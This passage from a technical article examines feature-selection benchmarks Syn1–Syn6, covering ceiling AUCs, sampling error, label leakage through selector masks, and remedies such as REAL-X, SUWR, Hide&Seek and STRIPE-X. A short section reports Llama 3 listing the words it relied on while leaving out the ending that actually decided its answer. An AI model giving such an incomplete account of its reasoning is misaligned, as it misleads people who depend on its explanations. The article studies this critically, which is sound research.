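ceiling AUC = 1/2 + E|η − η′| / (4π(1 − π))

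For example, suppose half the rows have a probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. Two random rows differ by 0.6 half the time, so E|η − η′| is 0.3, π is 0.5, and the ceiling is 0.8.

On Syn1, π is 1/2 by symmetry and E|η − η′| is about 0.20, which gives a ceiling of 0.70. For the other datasets, the expected distance follows from the distribution of U:

E|η − η′| = 2 ∫ F(u) (1 − F(u)) · e^u/(1 + e^u)² du

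where F(u) is the probability that U is at most u. On Syn4 to Syn6, F is the average of the two rules' distributions. Numerical integration gives these ceilings, accurate to about 0.002:

| | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling AUC | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.905 | 0.821 | 0.823 | 0.903 |
| Best score in the table | 0.690 | 0.892 | 0.902 | 0.787 | 0.789 | 0.878 |
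| Distance | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.025 |

An AUC of 0.69 is close to the best possible on Syn1, though it would be mediocre on most real tabular datasets. INVASE, Global and TabNet are all within 0.02 of the maximum, and a new method could beat INVASE by at most 0.010. Syn1 to Syn3 are useful for detecting bad methods but can hardly distinguish between good ones.

The switching datasets leave more room for improvement, and the Global row shows that finding the features is only part of the difficulty. The network in that row had all the information it needed to reach the ceiling, but its AUC fell short by 0.047 on Syn4, 0.039 on Syn5 and 0.045 on Syn6. With 10,000 rows, it did not fully learn how X11 switches between the rules.

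The ceiling also supports the finding by Ellinson and colleagues that the INVASE code used the standard Syn3 rule, not the printed hybrid one. Under the hybrid rule, U is usually so far from zero that the labels are nearly certain, and the ceiling would be about 0.99. The Global network would then score 0.09 below the ceiling despite having only four inputs. Under the standard rule, it scores 0.005 below.

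### Which gaps exceed the sampling error

A method's AUC would change a little on a different set of 10,000 test rows. Hanley and McNeil's approximation for this standard error, SE, with P positives, N negatives and an AUC of A, is

SE² ≈ (Q1 − A²)/N + (Q2 − A²)/P

where Q1 = A/(2 − A) and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A). Q1 estimates the chance that two random positives both rank above the same negative, and Q2 the chance that one positive ranks above two random negatives. With 5,000 of each and an AUC of 0.69, the standard error is 0.005. It falls to about 0.0035 at an AUC of 0.88, because a predictor that orders most pairs correctly has less room to vary.

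These figures are close to the standard deviations of the top rows in the table, so most of the variation between INVASE's runs could be sampling error. TabNet's standard deviation of 0.017 on Syn4 is nearly four times the sampling error, so its training was unstable there. Some runs probably learned the switch much better than others.

If two methods have separate test sets, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.4 times that of a single score. The last row below is twice the standard error of the difference, a common threshold for a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

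| | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabNet minus INVASE | −0.008 | +0.015 | −0.005 | −0.011 | +0.005 | +0.001 |
| TabNet minus Global | −0.004 | +0.019 | −0.003 | +0.002 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| INVASE minus Global | +0.004 | +0.004 | +0.002 | +0.013 | 0.000 | +0.019 |
| Threshold | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.010 |

TabNet and INVASE differ by more than the threshold only on Syn2. TabNet's leads on Syn5 and Syn6 and INVASE's on Syn1, Syn3 and Syn4 are too small to count, so "on par with INVASE" is a fair description, and counting wins per column would be misleading.

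The threshold applies to single runs. If the AUCs are averages over many runs with fresh data, the threshold would be lower and some of the smaller gaps might be real, but Arık and Pfister do not give the number of runs for this table. The threshold is too low for TabNet on Syn4 because it leaves out training instability.

Most of the gaps between the top three rows and the other four are far larger than the threshold. The exceptions are on Syn2 and Syn3, where Tree is level with Global. The trees found exactly the four planted features on both datasets, so the Tree and Global networks received the same inputs.

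### What the two reference rows measure

The No selection row shows how much irrelevant inputs hurt a network with limited data. On Syn1, the network scored 0.578 with X1, X2 and 98 noise inputs, and 0.686 with X1 and X2 alone. The noise inputs took away no information, but with 10,000 rows and 100 inputs, the network fitted chance patterns in the training data that did not carry over to the test rows. Yoon also attributes the gap to overfitting, which batch normalisation did not prevent.

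The size of this cost depends on the rule:

| | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global minus No selection | 0.108 | 0.084 | 0.046 | 0.216 | 0.122 | 0.166 |

The gain from selecting features before training is smallest on Syn3, whose mostly linear effects are easy to find among noise. It is largest on Syn4, where the network has to find a product, a sum of squares and a switch. In this setting, selecting features first clearly helps prediction, which is the use Yoon tested.

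On Syn1 to Syn3, the network in the Global row received exactly the planted features, so no selector could have given it a better list. TabNet's higher test AUC on Syn2, 0.892 against 0.873, must therefore come from a better predictor.

The type of layer may be one reason. TabNet uses gated linear units, which multiply one linear function of the inputs by a sigmoid (a curve from 0 to 1) of another. Subtracting one such unit from another can give x·σ(cx) − x·σ(−cx) = x·tanh(cx/2), where σ is the sigmoid. For small x this is close to cx²/2, so two units can produce almost exactly the squares in the Syn2 rule. Arık and Pfister also tuned TabNet's settings on validation data, which may account for some of the lead. They did not run TabNet's predictor on a fixed list of features, which would have measured the predictor's contribution directly.

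Arık and Pfister attribute TabNet's results on the switching datasets to its removal of features that are redundant in a given row. Their evidence is that TabNet beats Global on all three, but its leads on Syn4 and Syn5 are within the noise. Its lead on Syn6 is 0.020, about the same as on Syn2, where selection contributed nothing, so TabNet's better predictor alone could explain it.

INVASE's lead over Global on Syn6 is better evidence that instance-wise selection helps, because both scores came from the same type of network. The Global network received all the relevant inputs, so INVASE cannot have had more information about the label, but it could make the problem easier to fit. If the selector hides X7 to X10 in one half of the rows and X3 to X6 in the other, the network no longer has to learn from 10,000 rows to ignore them. Yoon draws the same conclusion from Syn4, where INVASE leads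 Global by 0.013, but INVASE's selections there were poor.

### What a missed or extra feature does to the AUC

The ceiling formula also works for a predictor that sees only some of the relevant features. η is then the probability of label 1 given the visible inputs, averaged over the hidden ones. The table shows how far the ceiling falls when the same list of features is used for every row and leaves out certain features.

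| Dataset | Hidden feature | Ceiling with all planted features | Ceiling without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syn1 | X1 or X2 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| Syn2 | any one of X3 to X6 | 0.899 | 0.835 |
| Syn3 | X8 | 0.905 | 0.894 |
| Syn3 | X8 and X9 | 0.905 | 0.86 |
| Syn4 | X11 | 0.821 | 0.72 |
| Syn4 | X1 or X2, or both | 0.821 | 0.761 |

Test AUC reliably detects when a selector misses a relevant feature in Syn1 or Syn2. Missing one factor of the product in Syn1 reduces the AUC to chance, and missing one of the squares in Syn2 lowers it by 0.064, many times the sampling error. On Syn1, for example, the lasso found 2.5% of the planted features and scored 0.498, about what guessing would give.

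Missing X8 on Syn3 lowers the AUC by only about 0.011, just above the threshold for a difference between two single runs. The lasso's results on Syn3 agree with this estimate. Its TPR of 75.3% means that it typically missed one of the four planted features, probably X8, as in the 2026 rerun. Although a quarter of its list was wrong, its AUC was 0.886, only 0.014 below Global.

L2X made more mistakes on Syn3 but lost little more AUC. It missed 42% of the planted features and selected irrelevant ones instead, and its AUC was still 0.862. The highest AUC possible with only X7 and X10 is about the same. These two inputs account for most of the variation in U, so a method can find only half of the planted features and still get an AUC that would look good in a results table.

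Irrelevant features don't affect the ceiling. They can lower the AUC only by making the network harder to train, and adding just a few has little effect. On Syn1, 98 irrelevant features lower the AUC by 0.108, or about 0.001 each if the drop grows evenly. At that rate, a selector could add five irrelevant features to every list before the AUC fell by one standard error. On Syn4, the drop per feature is about twice as large, but the drop from a single extra feature is still well below the measurement noise.

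On Syn4 with 100 inputs, INVASE has the best AUC in the column, 0.787, even though it missed a third of the planted features and 40.5% of the features it selected were irrelevant. Its TPR of 66.3% and FDR of 40.5% are almost exactly those of the fixed list X3 to X6 and X11. But that list cannot reach an AUC above 0.761, because it contains no information about the product of X1 and X2. The network that produced INVASE's AUC must therefore have received some information about the label in samples with negative X11, but we can't tell from the AUC whether INVASE selected X1 and X2 in some of those samples or the information came through leakage.

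On Syn5, INVASE and Global have the same mean test AUC, 0.784, so the AUC gives no reason to prefer either, but their lists of inputs are very different. INVASE has a TPR of 73.2% and an FDR of 23.7%. Global's list of seven inputs has a TPR of 100% and an average FDR of 43%. On average, INVASE's list for a particular row is shorter and has fewer irrelevant inputs, but it misses some of the relevant ones that Global includes.

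## How a method can reach a high AUC with the wrong features

Leakage can produce a result like INVASE's on Syn4 with 100 inputs, where the method had the best test AUC but a poor feature list. The selector receives the whole row, so it can predict the label itself and encode that prediction in its choice of features. The predictor then learns to infer the label from which features were chosen, regardless of their values.

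Jethani and colleagues tested L2X on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They let L2X select one pixel per image, and it classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received every pixel. The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits, so the choice of pixel must have conveyed the digit. When they passed the same selections to an independent evaluator, which had no chance to learn how L2X's choices encoded the digits, accuracy fell to 11.4%. Always answering "1" would give the same accuracy, because ones make up 11.4% of the test images.

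### How much a mask can carry

The selector can pass on the digit just by choosing a different pixel for each of the ten digits. Jethani and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Lemma 1, which assumes that the inputs fully determine the label, that there are no more classes than inputs, and that the training loss penalizes each selected feature. Under these conditions, the best selector and predictor that joint training could reach use at most one feature per row.

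The proof works by counting the masks that show at most one feature. With D inputs, there are D + 1 such masks, one that shows nothing and one for each input. These are enough to give every class its own mask. The predictor is then always right, and any further feature would add to the penalty without improving the prediction.

The labels of Syn1 to Syn6 are random, so the selector has to pass on a probability instead of a class. It can do this approximately by dividing the probability into levels and using a different mask for each level. With 11 inputs, there are 12 masks that show at most one feature and 67 that show at most two.

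On Syn1, a dozen steps are more than enough to approach the ceiling AUC without showing X1 or X2. Suppose the selector computes X1·X2 and sorts the rows into ten equally large groups by their probability of label 1. It shows no features for one group and a different feature from X3 to X11 for each of the other nine, and the predictor learns the average probability of each group. Only pairs of rows within the same group lose their order. Two random rows both land in a given group with a probability of 1/100. Their probabilities of label 1 then differ on average by at most half the group's range, and the ten ranges add up to at most 1. By the formula for the ceiling AUC, the loss is at most 1/200, or 0.005. This method would score at least 0.695, higher than any method in the TabNet table, with a TPR of 0%.

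Joint training does not always find such a code. INVASE selected exactly X1 and X2 on Syn1, although the code would have let it select fewer features. On MNIST, it selected nearly the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attributed to poor optimisation. Its accuracy still fell from 93.1% to 50.3% under the independent evaluator.

### Why selectors leave out the switch

On Syn4 to Syn6, leakage mostly affects whether X11 is selected. Lemma 2 of Jethani and colleagues covers rules in which each branch uses its own set of inputs. As described for TabNet, selecting X1 and X2 on one side and X3 to X6 on the other already indicates to the predictor which Syn4 rule applies. Selecting X11 as well would increase the penalty without improving the prediction, so the optimal selector never selects it.

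Ellinson and colleagues proved a version in 2026 that needs weaker assumptions. It covers any feature that matters only through the range its value falls in, as X11 matters only through its sign. Suppose a selector returns the correct list in every row, except that it leaves out X11 when X11 is positive. The predictor learns to treat a missing X11 as positive. Its predictions are the same in every row as with the correct selector, but half of the lists are one feature shorter, so the training loss is lower. The correct selector therefore does not minimise the loss.

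This argument also works when both branches use the same inputs. If U were X1·X2 for negative X11 and −X1·X2 otherwise, selecting X1 and X2 would not reveal the branch, and Lemma 2 would not apply. But hiding X11 on only one side of zero would still reveal its sign. Ellinson and colleagues conclude that a selector can hide a switch feature without loss in at least the share of rows where the feature falls in its most common range, which is half of the rows for X11.

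The result lets us predict the TPR on Syn4. A selector that misses only X11 in the negative rows has a TPR of 2/3 there and 1 elsewhere, for an average of 83%. If it misses only X11 in the positive rows instead, the average is (1 + 4/5)/2, or 90%. The last column shows INVASE's median TPR in the 2026 rerun.

| Dataset | X11 hidden if negative | X11 hidden if positive | X11 always hidden | INVASE |
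| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syn4 | 83% | 90% | 73% | 90% |
| Syn5 | 83% | 90% | 73% | 83% |
| Syn6 | 90% | 90% | 80% | 90% |

All three scores match those of a selector that hides X11 on one side. This is consistent with the direct count, in which INVASE selected X11 in about 51% of rows and L2X in about 58%.

The theorem does not determine whether the selector hides X11 in negative or positive rows. In the experiments of Jethani and colleagues, INVASE selected X11 in 41.1% of Syn4 rows. Assuming it found every other relevant feature, its TPR would be about 82% if it hid X11 mostly in negative rows and 87% if it did so mostly in positive rows. Its TPR was 80.6%, so this INVASE probably hid X11 mostly in negative rows.

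A method can also hide X11 in more than half the rows. When Ellinson and colleagues gave the inputs a correlation of 0.1, INVASE selected X11 in only 5.9% of rows in one run of each dataset, close to the 0% of Lemma 2.

### Random masks as a test and as a remedy

Yoon trained a fresh network on the selected features for the well-known table. This check can fail because the fresh network can learn the same code from the selector's masks, as Jethani and colleagues point out about ROAR, a benchmark that retrains in this way.

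EVAL-X instead trains the evaluator on random masks, hiding each input in each row with probability 1/2. The mask is independent of the row and its label, so the network can learn about the label only from the values shown. With enough data and capacity, it learns p(y | x_S) for every set S of inputs, which is the quantity in the formal goal of instance-wise selection. Researchers then run the network on rows masked by a selector and compute the evaluator AUC.

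REAL-X uses the same idea during training. Its predictor trains only on random masks, while its selector learns to pick features that let the predictor perform well, with a penalty λ for each feature selected. The predictor never trains on the selector's masks, so it cannot learn a code from them. As a control, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which uses the same optimiser and penalty but trains the two networks jointly.

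| Dataset | Method | TPR/FDR (%) | X11 selected (% of rows) | Test AUC | Evaluator AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syn4 | REAL-X | 98.4/10.7 | 100 | 0.782 | 0.774 |
| Syn4 | INVASE | 80.6/1.3 | 41.1 | 0.803 | 0.740 |
| Syn4 | BASE-X | 84.7/1.3 | 35.0 | 0.799 | 0.762 |
| Syn5 | REAL-X | 96.7/6.3 | 100 | 0.805 | 0.804 |
| Syn5 | INVASE | 80.4/3.1 | 47.2 | 0.806 | 0.783 |
| Syn5 | BASE-X | 75.6/1.6 | 24.5 | 0.805 | 0.773 |
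| Syn6 | REAL-X | 93.5/2.6 | 100 | 0.875 | 0.873 |
| Syn6 | INVASE | 86.3/1.1 | 37.6 | 0.886 | 0.868 |
| Syn6 | BASE-X | 83.5/1.1 | 27.2 | 0.886 | 0.867 |

On Syn4, INVASE has a higher test AUC than REAL-X but a lower evaluator AUC, and both gaps exceed the 0.013 that sampling error could explain. REAL-X selects X11 in every row of all three datasets. BASE-X selects it in about a third of rows or fewer, so the omission of X11 comes from joint training, not the optimiser.

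This comes with a higher FDR for REAL-X, 10.7% against 1.3% on Syn4. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to its predictor, which must handle random selections. In the rerun by Ellinson and colleagues, REAL-X's FDR on Syn4 fell from 15% with 10,000 training rows to 4% with a million, although they also had to lower λ.

On Syn6, missing the switch feature barely changes the evaluator AUC. REAL-X leads INVASE by only 0.005, which is within the noise. This is because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. In the Syn4 row from earlier, with X1 = 1.5 and X2 = 0.8, label 1 has a probability of 0.23. Without X11, an ideal evaluator averages this with the 0.56 that holds on the other side of the switch and predicts 0.40. This estimate is poor, but it still rises and falls with the true probability, so rows on the same side of the switch keep their order and only pairs from different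 sides can swap.

Jethani and colleagues also tested the methods on chest X-rays, where the label was an enlarged heart. L2X had an accuracy of 75.0%, which fell to 54.0% under the evaluator. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. These rankings are useful evidence because they do not depend on the evaluator, which REAL-X resembles.

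Test AUC can also mislead people who use it to choose a method's settings. Ellinson and colleagues ran INVASE with many values of λ, and the values that gave the highest AUC, 0.45 and 0.95, produced worse feature lists than the original paper's 0.1. REAL-X had its highest AUC when it selected the most features. Tuning by evaluator AUC is possible, but Jethani and colleagues warn that for a jointly trained method this relies on training that stops short of the optimum, where the method leaks.

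### Selecting features one step at a time

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an exact condition for leakage. A selector has no leakage if the probability that it chooses a set S depends only on the values in S, not on the label or any hidden value. The correct lists for Syn4 meet this condition. For example, the selector chooses X1, X2 and X11 because X11 is negative, and X11 is in the chosen set. If it left out X11, its choice would depend on a hidden value.

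Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), meets the condition by construction:

1. All features start out hidden.
2. A network receives the visible values and returns a probability of stopping and a probability for each feature that could come next.
3. The method either stops or reveals another feature, which it can never hide again.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to a limit of T steps, and a predictor then forecasts the label from what is visible.

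The selector receives only values that it ends up showing, so its choice cannot contain information about the others. The two networks can therefore train jointly without that risk.

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested the older methods on a small problem with ten coin flips and the target (x1·x2 + x3·x4 + x5·x6 + x7·x8 + x9·x10)². They used linear programming to approximate the best trade-off between list length and prediction error that is possible without leakage. L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X all beat this limit, while SUWR stayed within it. TabNet predicted the target perfectly from two features.

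This seems to contradict Ellinson and colleagues, who list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage, but the two papers apply different standards. For example, the task might be to predict the product of two coin flips, each 0 or 1. If either flip is 0, the product is 0, so showing one zero is enough. The shortest sufficient list has one feature in three of the four cases and two when both flips are 1, an average of 1.25. But for the pair (1, 0), the selector has to look at the 1 and then leave it out. Oosterhuis and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the list can reveal the hidden 1. A selector without feature leakage has to choose one flip before knowing the other, so it averages at least 1.5 features.

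A selector can therefore beat their limit by returning the shortest sufficient lists, which is the formal goal of instance-wise selection. In that case the mask adds no information about the label, because the shown values already determine it. TabNet's two features cannot determine the label, so its mask must have added information about it. For REAL-X, the result proves only that its selector uses values it does not show.

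On the six standard datasets, Oosterhuis and colleagues averaged five runs. These are their results on Syn4:

| Method | X11 selected (% of rows) | TPR/FDR (%) | Test AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2X | 56.5 | 79.2/34.7 | 0.781 |
| INVASE | 56 | 91/10.2 | 0.792 |
| TabNet | 99.7 | 91.5/29.5 | 0.789 |
| REAL-X | 100 | 99.9/41.9 | 0.748 |
| SUWR | 100 | 98.0/20.0 | 0.810 |

SUWR has the highest AUC, only 0.011 below the ceiling. Oosterhuis and colleagues think that leakage makes the other methods overfit, since a code that works on the training rows may not work on new ones. TabNet's masks almost always include X11, but nearly 30% of the features they select are irrelevant. REAL-X seems to have hardly varied its selection between rows in this run, since its scores are close to the 100/43 that a fixed list of X1 to X6 and X11 would get.

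SUWR's FDR of 20% is what a perfect ranking gets if every list has five features, so it probably used all T = 5 allowed steps on most rows. Oosterhuis and colleagues set T to the number of planted features on every dataset except Syn1, and set the penalty to zero on Syn2, Syn3 and Syn6. Without a penalty, stopping early has no benefit, so on those three datasets they effectively fixed the list length in advance, as L2X's k does. On Syn1, where SUWR could select up to four features, it learned to stop at two, with an FDR of 2.35%.

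The guarantee has drawbacks. SUWR must call the selector at every step, which becomes slow with many inputs. On one set of images, Oosterhuis and colleagues had it reveal patches of nine pixels at a time. SUWR must also choose its first input before seeing any values. This does little harm on Syn4 to Syn6, since X11 is the right first choice in every row. With the earlier rule Y = X1 and (X2 or X3), a SUWR selector that starts with X1 reveals all three inputs when X1 = 1 and X2 = X3 = 0, although X2 and X3 alone would determine the label.

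Some leakage may be unavoidable. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that if every combination of feature values can occur, a leak-free selector limited to one feature must choose that feature without regard to the row. They conjecture that under the same condition every leak-free selector is equivalent to some version of SUWR, but they have not completed the proof.

### Replacing hidden values with random ones

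Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, keeps joint training and removes the fixed placeholder that marks a value as hidden. For an input j with mask entry m_j, the predictor receives

z_j = m_j·x_j + (1 − m_j)·r_j

where r_j is a random value of the same feature, taken from another row. If the selector hides X11, the predictor receives an ordinary-looking number that has the wrong sign half of the time. It would then often apply the wrong rule, so hiding X11 now worsens the prediction.

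The mask entries are continuous, so the whole system can train by ordinary backpropagation. Like IC-INVASE, Hide&Seek raises the penalty during training. It uses λ_t = (t/T)²·λ_max, where t is the current pass over the data and T is the total number of passes, so the penalty is a quarter of its final strength halfway through.

Hide&Seek selected X11 in a median of 100% of rows on Syn4 to Syn6, with a TPR of 97% to 99% and an FDR of 3% to 4%. It has about 3,000 parameters and took 5 seconds, compared with 57,000 parameters and 76 seconds for REAL-X. Averaged over the six datasets, its TPR was 97.7% with the quadratic penalty schedule and 78.4% with a linear one.

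Ellinson and colleagues say that leakage would be impossible with all-or-nothing masks and replacement values drawn from the right distribution given the shown values. Their argument treats the set of shown features as fixed, but a selector chooses it after reading the row. Suppose the selector hides X11 whenever it is positive. The predictor then receives the real value, which is negative, in half of the rows and a random replacement in the rest, so 75% of the values it receives are negative. It can learn that a positive value always means X11 is positive, and that a negative value is genuine only two times in three. Some information therefore leaks even though the inputs are independent and the replacement values have the right distribution. Ellinson and colleagues raise the same problem about knockoffs, a more elaborate type of replacement value they also tried, but not about their own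 guarantee.

Random replacement penalizes leakage. With zeros as placeholders, the predictor loses no information when the selector hides X11 on one side of zero. With random values, it receives the wrong sign in a quarter of all rows. In the experiments, this was enough to prevent the problem. Soft masks leave a smaller gap because Hide&Seek counts an input with a mask entry of 0.4 as unselected, although 40% of its value still reaches the predictor.

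### What the evaluator can miss

With 11 inputs, the evaluator has to learn 2,048 prediction tasks, one for every set of features. Jethani and colleagues checked it by training a separate network for each set and scoring each selection with the matching network. On Syn5 and Syn6, the two approaches differed by at most 0.005. On Syn4, the evaluator's AUCs were too low by 0.011 to 0.027. L2X scored slightly higher than INVASE with the evaluator (0.742 and 0.740), but INVASE scored higher with the separate networks (0.767 and 0.759). REAL-X scored highest with both approaches.

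No such check is possible with 784 pixels. A random mask shows about 392 of them, and nearly always between 350 and 434, so the evaluator never trains on inputs that show only one pixel. The 11.4% for L2X on MNIST is therefore a score on inputs unlike any the evaluator was trained on. A better evaluator might score somewhat higher with one pixel, but it would not reach 96%. Ellinson and colleagues make the same objection to REAL-X, whose predictor also trains on masks that show about half of the inputs and then has to predict from very few selected inputs.

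Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, raise a problem that remains even if the evaluator is perfect. Encoding, their term for label leakage, means that someone who knows the shown values can predict the label better by also knowing that the selector chose to show them.

They prove that a selection with the best possible evaluator score never leaks. Below the best score, however, a selection that leaks can rank above one that doesn't. Their example has three coin flips, a, b and c, where c is a switch. The label equals a with 90% probability if c = 1, and b with 90% probability if c = 0. The evaluator score here is the average log of the probability that a perfect evaluator gives to the true label.

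| Features shown | Leaks | Log score | Evaluator AUC | STRIPE-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c, and a or b depending on c | no | −0.33 | 0.9 | −0.33 |
| a if c = 1, otherwise b | yes | −0.44 | 0.9 | −2.48 |
| always a | no | −0.61 | 0.7 | −0.61 |
| always c | no | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The selection that hides the switch gets a worse log score than the complete selection, but a better one than the two honest one-feature selections. Its AUC equals that of the complete selection, because without c the evaluator gives the label that matches the shown flip a probability of 70% instead of 90%, which changes no pair's order. The proof of Puli and colleagues is about the log score and does not extend to evaluator AUC, which papers on Syn4 to Syn6 report. A large drop from test AUC to evaluator AUC is good evidence of leakage, but the absence of a drop is not good evidence against it.

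REAL-X has the same weakness when it may select only a few features. Puli and colleagues limited it to one input on simulated data with a switch, and on at least 80% of rows it selected the relevant input and left out the switch. They also built images from four patches, in which the colour of one patch determined which of two animal photos the label came from. When limited to one patch, REAL-X always selected the correct animal photo, so it never selected the colour patch.

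Whether the evaluator's ranking is wrong here depends on what the list is for. A reader who always sees *a* gets an irrelevant flip in half of the rows. A reader who sees whichever of *a* or *b* matters in each row gets the relevant flip, but no hint that *c* was the reason it mattered. Puli and colleagues consider the second case worse because a reader may conclude that *c* is irrelevant.

Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the log score. The penalty is α times the mutual information between the label and whether the selector chose this list, given the shown values. In the example, this information is 0.10, so with α = 20, the value used in their experiments, the leaking selection's score falls to −2.48. They prove that for any leaking selection and any honest one, the honest one scores higher if α is large enough.

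They also applied STRIPE-X to the language model Llama 3 on artificial film reviews. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it named the adjective that described the film but left out the ending that determined which adjective that was. Its selections had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below the −0.69 that even a useless honest selection gets.

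STRIPE-X needs another trained model, which estimates how likely the selector is to choose each list. If this estimate is poor, a large α penalizes selections that do not leak, and a small α penalizes leaking selections too little. Puli and colleagues chose α = 20 because it ranked selections they knew did not leak above those they knew did. This check is possible only on data whose relevant features are known in advance.

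## Whether the rankings hold on other data and in other hands

Published results for L2X on Syn1 range from perfect to no better than guessing. *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (Adamczewski, Harder and Park, 2020) reports a score of 100. L2X has a TPR of 30% in the 2026 rerun and a test AUC of 0.498 in the TabNet table.

The AUC comes from data with 100 inputs, so it belongs to a different experiment. The other two figures use different metrics. Adamczewski and his co-authors report the Matthews correlation coefficient, times 100:

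MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

TP and FP count the planted and irrelevant features that a method selects, and FN and TN count the planted and irrelevant features that it leaves out. An exact list scores 1, and random lists average 0. If a method returns exactly as many features as the designer planted, K out of d inputs, the formula reduces to

MCC = (TPR − K/d) / (1 − K/d)

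By this formula, a TPR of 30% on Syn1 corresponds to an MCC of 14 on the 100-point scale, so the disagreement between 100 and 30 is real. The next table converts the MCCs of Adamczewski and colleagues to TPRs in percent, assuming lists of the correct length, and compares them with the TPRs from the rerun by Ellinson and colleagues.

| Method | Syn1, 2020 | Syn1, 2026 | Syn2, 2020 | Syn2, 2026 | Syn3, 2020 | Syn3, 2026 |
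| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2X | 100 | 30 | 100 | 75 | 97 | 43 |
| SHAP | 99 | 64 | 99 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| LIME | 100 | 19 | 100 | 100 | 57 | 96 |

INVASE found exactly the planted features of Syn1 and Syn2 in both papers.

L2X's poor showing in 2026 may be due to too little training. Too few rows cannot explain it, because Adamczewski and colleagues trained L2X on only 8,000. They made 125 passes over those rows to match the original number of iterations. Since 125 × 8,000 is a million, the original set-up probably made one pass over a million rows. Ellinson and her co-authors do not give their number of passes. If they also made one, they trained L2X on 10,000 rows once each, a hundredth of the intended training. That would explain its three-second running time and why it reached 100% on Syn1 when they gave it a million rows.

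SHAP's score on Syn1 depends on the model it explains. Ellinson and her co-authors applied it to XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program whose trees, like a random forest's, have trouble with a product of two inputs. With a million rows, SHAP's TPR rose from 64% to 98%.

LIME fits a linear model around each row, so its results depend on the width of the neighbourhood. Close to a row, the product X1·X2 has a slope of X2 in the direction of X1, which LIME can detect. Over the whole range of X2, the positive and negative slopes cancel. A narrow neighbourhood could therefore produce the 100% and a wide one the 19%.

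LIME's 57% on Syn3 may come from a different labelling rule. Adamczewski and colleagues print the L2X version, with −100 sin(2·X7), under which X7 nearly determines the label. Picking X7 and three of the other nine inputs at random would find half of the planted features on average. But L2X and SHAP found nearly all of them, which is hard under that rule, so the data may not match the printed formula. L2X's own code has a similar mismatch, using −100 sin(0.2·X1) where the paper prints −100 sin(2·X1).

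### L2X against INVASE in five papers

The absolute scores would matter less if every paper ranked the methods in the same order. On Syn4, four of these five papers rank INVASE above L2X. The first four rows give TPR/FDR in percent, and the last gives MCC times 100.

| Source | L2X | INVASE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yoon et al. (2019) | 79.5/21.8 | 99.8/10.3 |
| Jethani and colleagues (2021) | 78.5/22.0 | 80.6/1.3 |
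| Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024) | 79.2/34.7 | 91/10.2 |
| Ellinson and colleagues (2026) | 44/65 | 90/4 |
| Adamczewski and colleagues (2020), MCC | 66.0 | 57.3 |

Adamczewski and colleagues also found L2X ahead on Syn5 (64.5 to 50.0) and Syn6 (73.8 to 36.1). Their L2X did well, since even a perfect ranking cut off at five features would have an MCC of only about 83 on Syn4. Their INVASE did badly compared with the 2026 rerun, whose 90/4 corresponds to an MCC of nearly 90, although both papers used a penalty λ of 0.1 on Syn4. Adamczewski and colleagues trained INVASE for 10,000 iterations. Ellinson and her co-authors trained it for 10,000 epochs, which at ten batches per epoch is ten times as many updates, unless the two papers describe the same setting in different words.

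INVASE's TPR varies by almost 20 points among the papers that rank it ahead. Most of this variation comes from how often INVASE happened to select X11. The training loss does not reward selecting X11 in every row.

### Settings chosen with the answer in view

The number of relevant features is unknown in real data, but comparisons on Syn1 to Syn6 often use it. Ellinson and her co-authors used it to set the lengths of their feature lists, and Oosterhuis and colleagues used it to set SUWR's step limit. Adamczewski and colleagues chose L2X's k on Syn4 and Syn5 by maximising TPR minus FDR, which requires knowing which features are relevant.

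Other settings vary by dataset without using the planted list directly, such as the entropy penalty in TabNet and the reward r_M in InterpreTabNet. INVASE and L2X also use different activation functions on different datasets. For INVASE, Adamczewski and colleagues kept SELU on Syn4 to Syn6 but used ReLU on Syn1 to Syn3, where it gave better results. They also raised λ to 0.15 on Syn5, on the advice of INVASE's developers. Hide&Seek is less open to this criticism because it used the same activation function and maximum penalty (0.3) on all six datasets.

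A user who doesn't know which features are relevant would normally tune by test AUC, which sometimes doesn't distinguish between settings. Ellinson and her co-authors varied the exponent in Hide&Seek's penalty schedule, which is normally 2. As it rose from 2 to 5, the average AUC stayed at 0.83 while the FDR rose from 2.5% to 6.7%. Tuning by AUC does only mild harm here, but it can ruin INVASE's results entirely, as its performance with more inputs shows.

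### More inputs, fewer rows

Ellinson and her co-authors also ran the methods on data with 100 inputs, built like Yoon's, and reported F1 scores. The table includes INVASE results for λ = 1.2, which tuning suggested, and for λ = 0.6, which worked best. The F1 scores in the rows for Yoon are calculated from his average TPRs and FDRs.

| Method | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
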